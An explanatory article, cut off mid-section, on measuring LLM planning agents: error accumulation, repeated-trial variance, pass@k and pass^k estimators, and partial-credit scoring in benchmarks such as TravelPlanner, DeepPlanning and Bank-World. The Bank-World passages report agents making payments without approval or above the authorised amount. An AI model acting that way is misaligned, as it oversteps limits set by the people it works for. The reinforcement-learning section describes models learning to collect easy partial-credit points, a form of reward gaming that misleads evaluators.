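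The votes weren't fully independent, because the model repeatedly made mistakes on some positions, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such shared errors, the researchers discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. They had also supplied the strategy, so the result shows that an agent system can reliably execute a known plan but gives little evidence about whether the model could have found the plan.

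River Crossing supports Shojaee and colleagues better than the Tower of Hanoi does. With three pairs, the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, typically around the fourth move. The same model could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so accumulated slips can't explain such an early failure. It evidently had trouble choosing the moves, perhaps because it had seen few examples of the puzzle in training, as the researchers suggest.

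#### Newer models

Newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro do much better on long planning tasks than the models in the original dispute, as the results of Corrêa and colleagues show. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, still reports a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of.

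Any model with a step accuracy below 100% will eventually see its score collapse as plans get longer, so where the collapse happens is more informative than whether it happens. Even the position understates progress, because a model must halve its error rate to solve puzzles with one more disk at the same accuracy. Moving the point of 50% accuracy from 8 disks to 12 requires reducing errors from one in about 370 moves to one in about 5,900.

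## What can one trial per question tell you?

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 69-step plan in about half of its trials. If an evaluator gives it that task once, the score is 1 or 0, and neither is close to the agent's real chance of success. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most papers on agents report scores from a single run of the benchmark.

One trial per task can give a useful estimate of accuracy on a large set of tasks, because luck on individual tasks partly cancels out. It does not show whether the agent would solve the same tasks again.

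### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 deterministic tasks. A always solves the same 60 and never solves the other 40. B has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five trials (pass@5) | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks solved in all five trials (pass^5) | 60% | 8% |
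| Variation between runs (one standard deviation) | 0 points | 4.9 points |

B's figures are 1 − 0.4⁵ for pass@5, 0.6⁵ for pass^5 and √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) for the standard deviation, which measures how much a typical run differs from the average.

A single run gives an unbiased estimate for both agents, meaning the average over many runs would be 60%. But about a quarter of B's runs would score below 55% or above 65%. And if B scores exactly 60%, its results look just like A's, with 60 ones and 40 zeros.

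A second run would distinguish A from B, because A's results would be identical while B's would change on about 48 tasks. B's chance of one success and one failure on each task is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

Which agent is better depends on how people use it. If a validator can check the plans, a user can solve 99% of tasks by asking B for five plans and keeping one that works. A user who carries out the first plan unchecked would do better with A, at least after learning which tasks it can handle.

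Real agents can differ in the same way. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tested web agents in which a planner model writes a plan and an executor model carries it out in a browser. They ran each agent system five times on each of 158 hard tasks. When the plan was a list of subgoals, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, each working as both planner and executor, had the same published success rate, which corresponds to 17 successes in 790 trials. GPT-4.1-mini's successes came from eight tasks, while Qwen's came from four, which it solved in 85% of trials.

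To show this difference, Zambrano and colleagues split the success rate into two factors:

success rate = share of tasks solved at least once × success rate on those tasks.

The second factor measures consistency. With one trial per task, it is always 100%, because any task solved at least once was solved in its only trial.

### How much of the variation is chance?

From here on, pᵢ stands for an agent system's chance of success on task i. An evaluator runs K trials at each of N tasks and averages the scores. Two things make the result uncertain:

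- **Chance within a task.** A single trial has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging K independent trials reduces this to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K.
- **Differences between tasks.** Another set of tasks might have been easier or harder. The variance of the chances themselves, Var(pᵢ), measures this.

The law of total variance allows us to add the two. For one task picked at random, the variance of the average score is Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/K, where E means the average over tasks. Averaging over N independently chosen tasks divides this by N:

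Var(accuracy) = (Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/K) / N.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this formula to language models and treats the benchmark as a random sample from a larger population of tasks. If an evaluator cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, the first term disappears, and enough trials can make the uncertainty as small as they like.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For agents A and B on 100 tasks, as estimates of accuracy on *new* tasks, the standard errors are:

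| Trials per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 5 | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |

A gets the same score every time it repeats the same tasks, but after one trial that score is just as uncertain as B's. A different 100 tasks might have included 55 or 65 that A can solve, and repeating the original tasks doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

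The first row is the same for both agents because, when K is 1, the two terms always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average accuracy. An evaluator can therefore calculate the correct standard error for new tasks, √(μ(1 − μ)/N), from one trial per task. However, one trial per task doesn't show how much of that uncertainty more trials would remove.

Most agents fall between A and B. Miller works through a case in which the probability of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. Random variation between trials of the same task then makes up two-thirds of the total variance, so adding trials can't reduce the variance by more than that. Two trials per task reduce it by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths.

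The same calculation works with real results. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) had language models play 119 Chinese-chess endgames three times each against a strong chess program. The models had to force checkmate, which requires planning several moves ahead, although this isn't classical planning because an opponent makes half the moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 79 of 357 games, or 22.1%. It won 7 positions three times, 19 twice and 20 once, and never won the other 73.

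For a position with c successes in K trials, c(K − c) / (K(K − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance between trials on that position. With three trials, this equals 1/3 for the 39 positions with mixed results and 0 for the others, for an average of 0.109. The total variance is 0.221 × 0.779 = 0.172, so about 63% of it comes from chance differences between trials on the same position. The standard error is 3.8 points with one trial per position and 2.9 with three, and adding trials without adding positions can't reduce it below 2.3.

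### More trials or more tasks?

Both terms in the formula shrink as N grows, but only one shrinks as K grows. If new tasks are free, an evaluator with a fixed number of trials should therefore spend each one on a new task. With Miller's evenly spread chances and 1,000 trials, the standard errors are:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 points |
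| 200 | 5 | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 20 | 4.3 points |

New tasks are nearly free when a program generates them, as in NATURAL PLAN. They are expensive when people have to write and check each one, as in *BANGLAPLAN*. If adding a task costs as much as c trials, the formula gives the best number of trials per task as

K = √(c × E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / Var(pᵢ)).

In Miller's example, the ratio of the two variances is 2, so if adding a task costs as much as running 50 trials, the evaluator should run about ten trials per task.

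A common mistake is to count repeated trials as new tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each. Its average score was 48.25%. Treating the 400 results as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for new tasks was 7.3 points. With more trials per task, the incorrect figure would fall towards zero, even though the evaluator would still have seen only 20 tasks.

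### How to estimate pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators could estimate pass@5 by running five trials and checking for a success, but they can get more from the data by running K trials, where K is at least k, and considering every possible group of k. If an agent succeeds in cᵢ of K trials at task i, the standard estimators are the averages over tasks of

- pass@k: 1 − C(K − cᵢ, k) / C(K, k)
- pass^k: C(cᵢ, k) / C(K, k)

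where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a.

Suppose an agent solves a task in three of five trials. The five trials form ten pairs. Both trials succeed in three of the pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%.

Milletarì and Kundu show that raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because it can count the same successful trial more than once. Here, this method gives 0.6² = 36% for pass^2. The error can be large. If an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, the method gives a pass^20 of 36%, while the standard estimator gives 0.

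*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used the shortcut for 507 business tasks with 20 trials each, so its pass^20 figures are somewhat too high. They still differ greatly from single-trial accuracy and from pass@20. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on accuracy (58.3%) but second on pass^20 (46.9%).

Two models can swap ranks depending on whether a task must be solved once or every time. In *Bank-World* (2026), which has 25 banking tasks, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once in eight trials but none in all eight. Claude Opus solved 17 at least once and six in all eight.

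Average accuracy also isn't enough to calculate these measures. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had had a 22.1% chance of winning from every Chinese-chess position, its pass@3 would have been 52.7% and its pass^3 1.1%. The actual figures were 38.7% and 5.9%, because it was much better at some positions than others.

#### Small numbers of trials

Five successes in five trials don't prove that an agent always solves a task, because an agent with a 55% chance of success on each trial would get the same result about one time in 20. Repeated failures are just as hard to interpret, which affects one of Zambrano and colleagues' conclusions.

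The researchers called a task hard if five models without a separate planner failed it in all 25 trials. Agents with a planning component later solved 45 of these 158 tasks at least once, which the researchers attribute to planning. But they tested 39 configurations of these agents five times each, for a total of 195 attempts per task. If every attempt at a task had a 2% chance of success, 25 attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, while 195 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The extra attempts alone may therefore explain why some of the 45 tasks were solved.

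### Repeated runs of coding agents

The largest experiment on this kind of randomness, by Bjarnason and colleagues, tested agents on coding. They ran all 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on each of 500 software problems. This produced 60,000 trajectories, the complete records of an agent's attempts at a task. They used automated software tests to determine whether each attempt succeeded.

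The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Two runs chosen at random would usually differ by less than the best and worst of ten. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they would differ by about 1.7 points on average, which is still enough to produce many of the two- or three-point improvements that researchers report.

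| | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 1.5 points |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 1.1 points |

If these agents had been like agent B, with the same chance of solving every problem, both standard deviations would have been about 2.1 points. Comparing the variances suggests that randomness within tasks made up roughly half of the total variance for DeepSWE-preview and a quarter for Devstral-2, although ten runs give only a rough estimate.

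Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs an evaluator needs to detect an improvement, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. At the median variation between runs, the evaluator needs to run each agent twice to detect a 5-point improvement, nine times for 2 points and 36 times for 1 point.

Those numbers apply to the same 500 problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises measuring noise only by repeating a benchmark, because this leaves out the luck of which tasks the benchmark contains. An evaluator could run 36 trials, establish a 1-point improvement on those problems, and still not know whether it would hold for another 500. Testing both agents on the same tasks reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

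Coding agents probably vary more between runs than an agent that writes a short plan in one go. They read files, run commands and react to the output, so a small difference can change the rest of the run. For example, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens and then worded their next thought differently. One run looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the problem.

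### Why temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem

That example came from a test at temperature 0, where server load can still affect how the hardware rounds numbers, which can change the token the model picks. Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses shared the same first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

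All 1,000 answers were identical when the software did the arithmetic in the same order regardless of how many requests arrived. That software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds to process a batch of requests, compared with 26 for the usual software. An agent that uses tools could still give different answers if, for example, a website returned different search results.

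In the coding experiment, temperature 0 delayed the point at which runs diverged but didn't make the scores more stable. With DeepSWE-preview and the simpler harness, the median position of the first different token moved from 5 to 56, but the standard deviation of scores between runs stayed at 1.0 point. For Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

Even perfect repeatability wouldn't necessarily give a better estimate of accuracy. Miller considers true-or-false questions where the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model always gives its more probable answer, every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0%, which in effect turns agent B into agent A. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total variance with one trial stays the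 same. Wang observed this trade-off in CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from chance within questions at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Lowering the temperature also changes the agent under test, so Miller advises against changing it to reduce noise. For example, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. If users will run an agent at temperature 1.0, evaluators should test it at 1.0 and average several trials.

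### Repeated trials on planning and diagnosis

Evidence from planning tasks is thinner, but it points the same way. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, a field that uses mathematics to plan and schedule the use of limited resources. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the Claude Code harness attempted 107 tasks three times:

| | Easy (32 tasks) | Medium (41 tasks) | Hard (34 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
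| Solved at least once | 18 | 18 | 11 |
| Solved all three times | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Of the 47 tasks that the agent solved at least once in three runs, it solved only 14 every time. The true variation could be slightly larger, because the researchers picked one of the runs for being close to their main published result.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) measured variation on travel tasks from *DeepPlanning*, which averages scores over four runs. With small models, the standard deviation between runs on the same night was typically 2.3 points and at most 4.2. Scores for an unchanged agent system also drifted by up to 5 points between nights. The formula above assumes that trials are independent, so it doesn't cover a shift that affects a whole run. Four trials on one night would agree with each other but could all be several points from the next night's result. The researchers therefore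 mostly compared runs from the same machine on the same night.

A similar shift may have affected a study of fault diagnosis. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 cases of failures in online services and scored each agent's first answer against the labelled cause. This resembles exact match because most cases have a single stored answer. Three runs of the Codex harness with the model GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%.

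That is a wide spread even for a small benchmark. Luna's result changed between runs on about a third of the cases, which implies that its score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points across independent runs. Three such runs would differ by this much only about one time in 50. Luck is still a reasonable explanation, because Luna's spread was the widest of the five agent systems that the researchers ran three times.

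The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol was much more consistent. Its runs differed by at most 4.5 points, and only 7–8% of cases had mixed results. The share of cases it solved at least once was only 2–7 points higher than Luna's. Sol's higher accuracy therefore came mainly from solving the same cases more reliably, which a single run of each model couldn't have shown.

#### Harmless variation under exact match

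Exact match can make an agent look less consistent than it is. Suppose an agent always finds a valid time for Harold and Patrick's meeting but chooses among the six valid half-hour slots at random. With a validator that accepts any valid slot, its pass^5 is 100%. With exact match, its chance of success is 1/6 per trial, so its pass@5 is 60% and its pass^5 is about 0.01%. More trials would estimate the 1/6 rate more precisely, but exact match would still count a harmless choice of slot as a failure.

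Pass@k also loses its practical meaning under exact-match scoring. A user with a validator can find a working plan among five attempts. But nobody outside the benchmark has the reference plan, so a user can't tell which attempt matches it.

One advantage of exact match for repeated trials is that the scorer adds no noise of its own, unlike the language-model judge that La Malfa and colleagues used.

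### Tasks that come in groups

Tasks often come in groups that share a structure. In NATURAL PLAN, for example, every trip-planning task depends on the same way of counting travel days. The formula has so far treated tasks as independent.

Milletarì and Kundu handle groups by applying the law of total variance once more. They use three levels: scenarios (such as retail or banking), tasks within a scenario, and trials at each task. With S scenarios, N tasks in each and K trials per task, the variance of the overall average is

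(variance between scenarios)/S + (variance between tasks)/(SN) + (variance within tasks)/(SNK).

Extra trials reduce only the last term, and extra tasks of the same kind don't reduce the first. GPT-4's accuracies on NATURAL PLAN's three types of task average 39.8%. The standard error of that average is about 0.8 points if only those three types matter, but about 4.6 points if they stand for planning tasks in general, because three is a small sample. Even the larger figure assumes that the three types were chosen at random, and the designers didn't choose them that way.

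Ignoring groups of related questions can make a score look far more certain than it is. Miller calculated standard errors for a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for these groups about tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Keeping the levels separate can also show where an improvement comes from. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on the business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Accuracy rose in all five scenarios, with gains ranging from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in banking support. But pass@20 hardly changed, so the training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve rather than helping it solve new ones. In banking support, the observed success rate rose on 69 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7.

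### The case for a single trial

Running every task ten times costs ten times as much as running it once. The coding experiment used more than 25 billion tokens, and Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that many academic groups can't afford this. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) repeated one of its planning experiments three times with one model and found that the variation was small compared with the differences between methods. It ran two other models once to save time and money.

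On a large benchmark, a single run is often enough to compare models. GPT-4 scored 31.1% on 1,600 trip-planning tasks, with a standard error of 1.2 points. GPT-3.5 scored 7.3% on the same tasks, and chance can't plausibly explain a 24-point gap.

Some agents also vary very little. In *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of planning under changing constraints, GPT-5 models' accuracy varied by no more than 3% across three runs, and the gap between them and other models was much larger. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same result in all three runs on 93 of 100 tasks, passing 65 and failing 28, so it was close to being agent A. Repeating such a benchmark adds little, because the standard deviation between runs was 1.2 points, while the standard error for new tasks is about 4.7 points and can only be reduced by adding tasks.

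A stable total is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, however, because answers that change from right to wrong are offset by others that change from wrong to right. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which tests agents that use chemistry software, one agent's total score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across runs, while 59% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Agent B's total would vary by about the same amount, although it solves hardly any task reliably.

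Evaluators who can't repeat every task can repeat a random sample. Running a second trial on 200 of NATURAL PLAN's 1,600 trips, chosen at random, would add an eighth to the number of trials. Evaluators could then estimate the share of tasks whose result changes between trials, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That is easily enough to distinguish an agent like A, whose results never changed, from one like B, whose results changed on nearly half the tasks.

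## When is partial credit more informative, and when does it mislead?

Exact match gives a score of 0 to both a travel plan with one flight on the wrong day and a blank answer. Partial credit separates them by giving each plan a score between 0 and 1. Benchmark designers have to decide how much weight each part of a plan gets, and different weights can change how the same agents rank.

### Four ways to give part of a mark

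| Method | Score for one plan |
|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction rate | constraints met / constraints in the task |
| Weighted checkpoints | (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) |
| Overlap with the reference | reference items that the plan contains / items in the reference |
| Progress before the first error | correct steps before the first error / steps in the task |

In the second formula, checkpoint i has a score sᵢ from 0 to 1 and a weight wᵢ. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to grade agents that do office work through typed commands. If all weights are equal and every checkpoint is either passed or failed, the second formula reduces to the first.

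Partial credit also depends on the unit being scored. In GPT-4o's trip from Berlin to Munich and Dubrovnik, the second flight is dated a day late. The plan's overlap with the reference is 83% if the scorer counts fields, but 50% if it counts whole flights. Progress before the first error is also 50%. If the wrong date had been on the first flight instead, progress would be 0 and the overlap would be unchanged.

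For an agent with a constant step accuracy p, the expected progress on a plan of n steps is (p + p² + … + pⁿ)/n. On 50-step plans, the same agents look very different under three scores:

| Step accuracy | Share of steps right | Progress before first error | All steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 98% | 62% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 78% | 61% |

Partial credit based on a reference plan still penalises valid alternatives. If the scorer compares the day, start and end of Harold and Patrick's half-hour meeting with the reference answer of 9:30 to 10:00, the equally correct 14:30 to 15:00 gets 33%. An answer of 9:30 to 10:30 gets 67%, even though that meeting is twice as long as requested. The constraint satisfaction rate avoids this problem.

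### Two agents, ten tasks

Suppose there are ten tasks with ten constraints each. Agent C meets nine of the ten constraints on every task. Agent D solves five tasks completely and returns nothing for the other five.

| | Partial credit | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 90% | 0% |
| Agent D | 50% | 50% |

C leads by 40 points on partial credit, and D leads by 50 on exact match. Which agent is better depends on what a user can do with a plan that breaks one constraint. If the only problem is a restaurant with the wrong cuisine, the user can choose another restaurant and get ten good plans from C. If the plan is over budget, fixing it may mean starting again. C is more useful only if a near miss is worth more than half as much as a complete plan. D's failures are also easier to notice because D returns a blank page when it fails.

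Neither score is enough alone. An agent that always met five of the ten constraints would have the same partial credit as D and the same exact score as C. With both scores, and if a complete plan always gets full credit, it is possible to work out the average credit on the tasks that an agent failed:

credit on failed tasks = (partial credit − exact score) / (1 − exact score).

This is 90% for C and 0% for D.

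### TravelPlanner's micro and macro rates

TravelPlanner, which a team at Ohio State University released in 2024, was an early agent benchmark to report both kinds of score. An agent searches a database of nearly four million records and plans a trip of several days. "Hard" constraints are the user's stated requirements, such as a budget. "Commonsense" constraints are unstated, such as not being on two journeys at once. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) gives the formulas for the two pass rates:

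- micro pass rate = constraints passed in all plans / constraints in all plans
- macro pass rate = plans that pass every constraint / all plans

The micro rate pools constraints across trips, so a trip with ten constraints counts twice as much as a trip with five. The benchmark calculates both rates separately for each category. Its final pass rate is the share of plans that pass everything.

The first results were very low. *TREK* (2026), a later travel benchmark, notes that an agent using GPT-4-Turbo had a final pass rate of 0.6%, or six of the 1,000 test trips. The model trained in *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has since reached 56.9%, and *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) reached 52.65% with a smaller model that plans several days in parallel. A system that handed the constraints to a conventional solver had already reached 93.9%, so most of the tasks could be solved.

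Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 without extra training:

| GPT-5 on TravelPlanner | Micro | Macro |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense constraints | 81.0% | 23.4% |
| Hard constraints | 75.4% | 71.1% |
| Everything | – | 21.2% |

The micro rates suggest that GPT-5 was slightly better at common sense than at following stated requirements (hard constraints). The macro rates suggest the opposite, because only 23% of its plans were free of commonsense errors. Those errors, typically visiting the same restaurant twice or not returning to the departure city, were spread over many plans that were otherwise mostly right. Hard-constraint failures were concentrated in fewer plans, which is why the micro and macro rates for hard constraints are so close.

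### How *DeepPlanning* builds and scores its tasks

*DeepPlanning* has 120 trips, each in a Chinese and an English version, and 120 shopping tasks. Its designers at Alibaba work backwards from a solution. For a trip, they start with a departure city, a destination and dates. For shopping, they start with a set of products on a theme, such as clothes for spring travel. They then add two layers of constraints:

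- Personal requirements appear in the request, such as a flight after 7:00 AM or a product with a rating above 4.7.
- Environmental constraints come to light only when the agent uses its tools. An attraction may be closed on the planned day, or a coupon may make a cart of more expensive products the cheapest overall.

They then change the database entries until exactly one optimal solution remains. This has the same effect as *BANGLAPLAN*'s tie-breaking rules, without adding artificial instructions to the request. Next, a language model writes the request in conversational English or Chinese, and human experts check that it is clear and solvable.

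Uniqueness matters most for shopping, where the scorer compares the agent's cart with a stored one. For trips, a program tests the itinerary against rules:

- The *commonsense score* covers 21 checkpoints in eight groups. Each group is worth 1/8, and the plan earns it only by passing every checkpoint in the group.
- The *personal score* is 1 if the plan meets all of the user's requirements and 0 otherwise.
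- The *composite* is the average of these two scores.
- A plan is *fully correct* only if both scores are perfect.

These are some of the results for trips with 2025 models, averaged over four trials per task:

| Model | Commonsense | Personal | Composite | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-high | 88.5 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 35.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, with thinking | 79.3 | 70.9 | 75.1 | 22.7% |
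| o3 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 66.1 | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-Max, with thinking | 64.0 | 61.7 | 62.8 | 13.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.1 | 57.7 | 62.4 | 5.9% |
| Seed-1.8-high | 43.6 | 56.7 | 50.1 | 0.0% |

GPT-5.2-high had a composite score of 85.8, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. By the formula above, its failed plans earned 78% credit on average.

o3 beat Qwen3-Max on the composite score, 66.1 to 62.8, because it was much better at common sense, but Qwen3-Max got more plans fully correct, 13.8% to 11.3%. The gap in full correctness could easily be chance, since it is only 2.5 points on 120 different trips. A larger reversal appears in shopping, where the partial score is the share of reference products that end up in the agent's cart. Qwen3-Max beat Gemini-3-Flash on that score, 82.6 to 80.6, but got fewer carts exactly right, 43.5% to 51.7%.

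One likely reason for such gaps is that the agents choose the parts well but combine them badly. In 140 of Claude 4.5 Opus's failed attempts, the designers found that the most common errors concerned the plan as a whole, such as overlapping activities or a missed combination of products and coupons. In a shopping task, an agent that chooses the cheapest version of each product could match most of the reference cart but miss the one substitution needed for the coupon to apply.

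### Where exact scores are close to zero

Partial credit is most useful when a benchmark is too hard for the agents being tested. In *DeepPlanning*, eight model configurations never produced a fully correct trip, but their composite scores ranged from 24.7 to 50.1, so some were clearly better than others.

In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used checklists to score plans for 467 tasks, ranging from staff rotas to emergency response. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters each solved less than 0.3% of the tasks, but they met 22.8%, 25.7% and 30.1% of the checklist items, respectively. Someone developing small models could see progress in the checklist scores but not in the share of tasks solved.

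Partial credit can also separate small mistakes from serious ones. *Bank-World* includes a task in which an agent updates an equipment loan and pays two suppliers. Gemini 4 Argon completed it in one of eight attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in none, so their exact scores are nearly the same, but their average partial scores were 0.939 and 0.116. Gemini's usual mistake was to overwrite an earlier review note and lose some of its contents. Claude did that too, and in five attempts it also paid the suppliers $21,320 more than it was authorised to.

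Average partial credit doesn't easily show whether an agent's failures are mostly near misses. Lai and colleagues conclude that many failures in their 362 tasks are near misses rather than early breakdowns. The seven models they tested averaged roughly 56–70% credit on failed tasks. This fits their conclusion, but a mixture of almost complete and almost empty attempts could give the same average. Their description of individual cases is better evidence. In one type of task, for example, agents had to remove an outdated entry and create its replacement, and they often did one and stopped.

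### Easy points, arbitrary weights and fatal flaws

Adding easy constraints raises every agent's partial score. If designers added ten trivial constraints to each of the ten tasks above, agent C would go from 90% to 95%, and an agent that met half of the original constraints would go from 50% to 75%. The gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 20, although neither agent had changed.

An agent may even earn credit for doing nothing. One task in *ClawForge* concerns a partly prepared software release in Berlin. Four representative checks are that an existing to-do item is still there, that it has no duplicate, that the agent has written a handover file, and that the agent has added a missing calendar entry. An agent that typed no commands would pass the first two. If these four were the only checks and had equal weight, it would score 50%. A partial score therefore needs a baseline,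 which designers can get by running an agent that does nothing.

The weights in a composite score are a matter of judgment, and they can determine which model scores higher. *DeepPlanning* weights the commonsense and personal scores equally in its composite. If the commonsense score had less than about a third of the weight, Qwen3-Max would overtake o3 on the composite as well.

The same weights penalize some minor faults more than fatal ones. A trip with two activities at the same time is impossible to carry out, but if everything else is right, it loses only one of the eight commonsense groups and gets a composite score of 93.75%. A trip whose only fault is an addition error in the budget gets the same score. A workable trip with a hotel that lacks the washing machine the user asked for loses the whole personal score and gets 50%.

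#### Mandatory requirements

Designers can stop a fatally flawed plan from earning points by making some requirements mandatory. *Bank-World* does this in 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In 25 of them the agent works alone, and the reward is

reward = G × (weight of the criteria passed / total weight),

where G is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. In the other 25, the agent deals with a simulated bank manager, and the reward averages the results of program checks and of criteria judged by a language model, again with mandatory requirements. For example, agents made 41 payments without proper approval or for an amount that differed from the approved one, and all 41 attempts scored 0.

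This brings partial credit much closer to an all-or-nothing score. In the 25 tasks without the manager, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0 in 112 of its 200 attempts, got full marks in 84 and scored somewhere in between in only four.

Even so, the order of the models depends on the score. Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average reward than Claude in those tasks, 0.513 to 0.438, but fewer full passes, 77 to 84. In the tasks with the manager, it also depends on which language model judges the criteria:

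| Model | Average reward, GPT-6.1 Sol as judge | Average reward, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | Full passes, GPT-6.1 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 0.566 | 44.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 0.571 | 36.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 0.465 | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 0.422 | 36.5% |

Claude has the most full passes with either judge. It also has the highest average reward when GPT-6.1 Sol is the judge, but Gemini leads by 0.005 when Claude is the judge. GPT-6.1 Sol is a close second on full passes but well behind Gemini on average reward, because 112 of its attempts scored 0 and only three earned partial credit.

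The judges agreed on 96.4% of individual criteria, but disagreement on one mandatory requirement can change a reward from nearly 1 to 0. None of the differences between models in this table is statistically reliable. Claude's average reward has a wide 95% interval, from 0.391 to 0.682, because there were only 25 tasks. The table is stronger evidence that close rankings are fragile than that any of these models is best at banking.

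Mandatory requirements don't remove the need for a baseline. An agent that does nothing is certain to score 0 on all 25 tasks without the manager and on 20 of the 25 with the manager. On the other five, the maximum reward the scoring formula allows it ranges from 0.67 to 0.90, depending on the task, if the judge passes every other criterion.

### Do agents trained on partial credit collect easy points?

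Developers also use these scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If partial credit rewards a model for meeting the easy constraints, the model might learn to meet those and ignore the rest.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write answers that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One version of the training gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring taught it both. When the two constraints were about equally hard, both methods tended to work.

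Their theory explains why. In its simplest form, training pushes up an answer in proportion to

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a model gives a half-right answer 40% of the time, a fully right one 1% of the time and a useless one otherwise. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.21.

| Answer | Push with partial credit | Push with all-or-nothing scoring |
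|---|---|---|
| Half right | 0.40 × (0.5 − 0.21) = +0.116 | 0.40 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.004 |
| Fully right | 0.01 × (1 − 0.21) = +0.008 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = +0.010 |

Partial credit pushes the model towards half-right answers about 15 times as strongly as towards fully right ones. The model can get stuck on half-right answers for a long time, even though fully right answers earn a higher reward.

The opposite can happen when a model almost never succeeds. Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 180 TravelPlanner requests, with five training runs for each type of reward. These are the final pass rates after 500 training steps:

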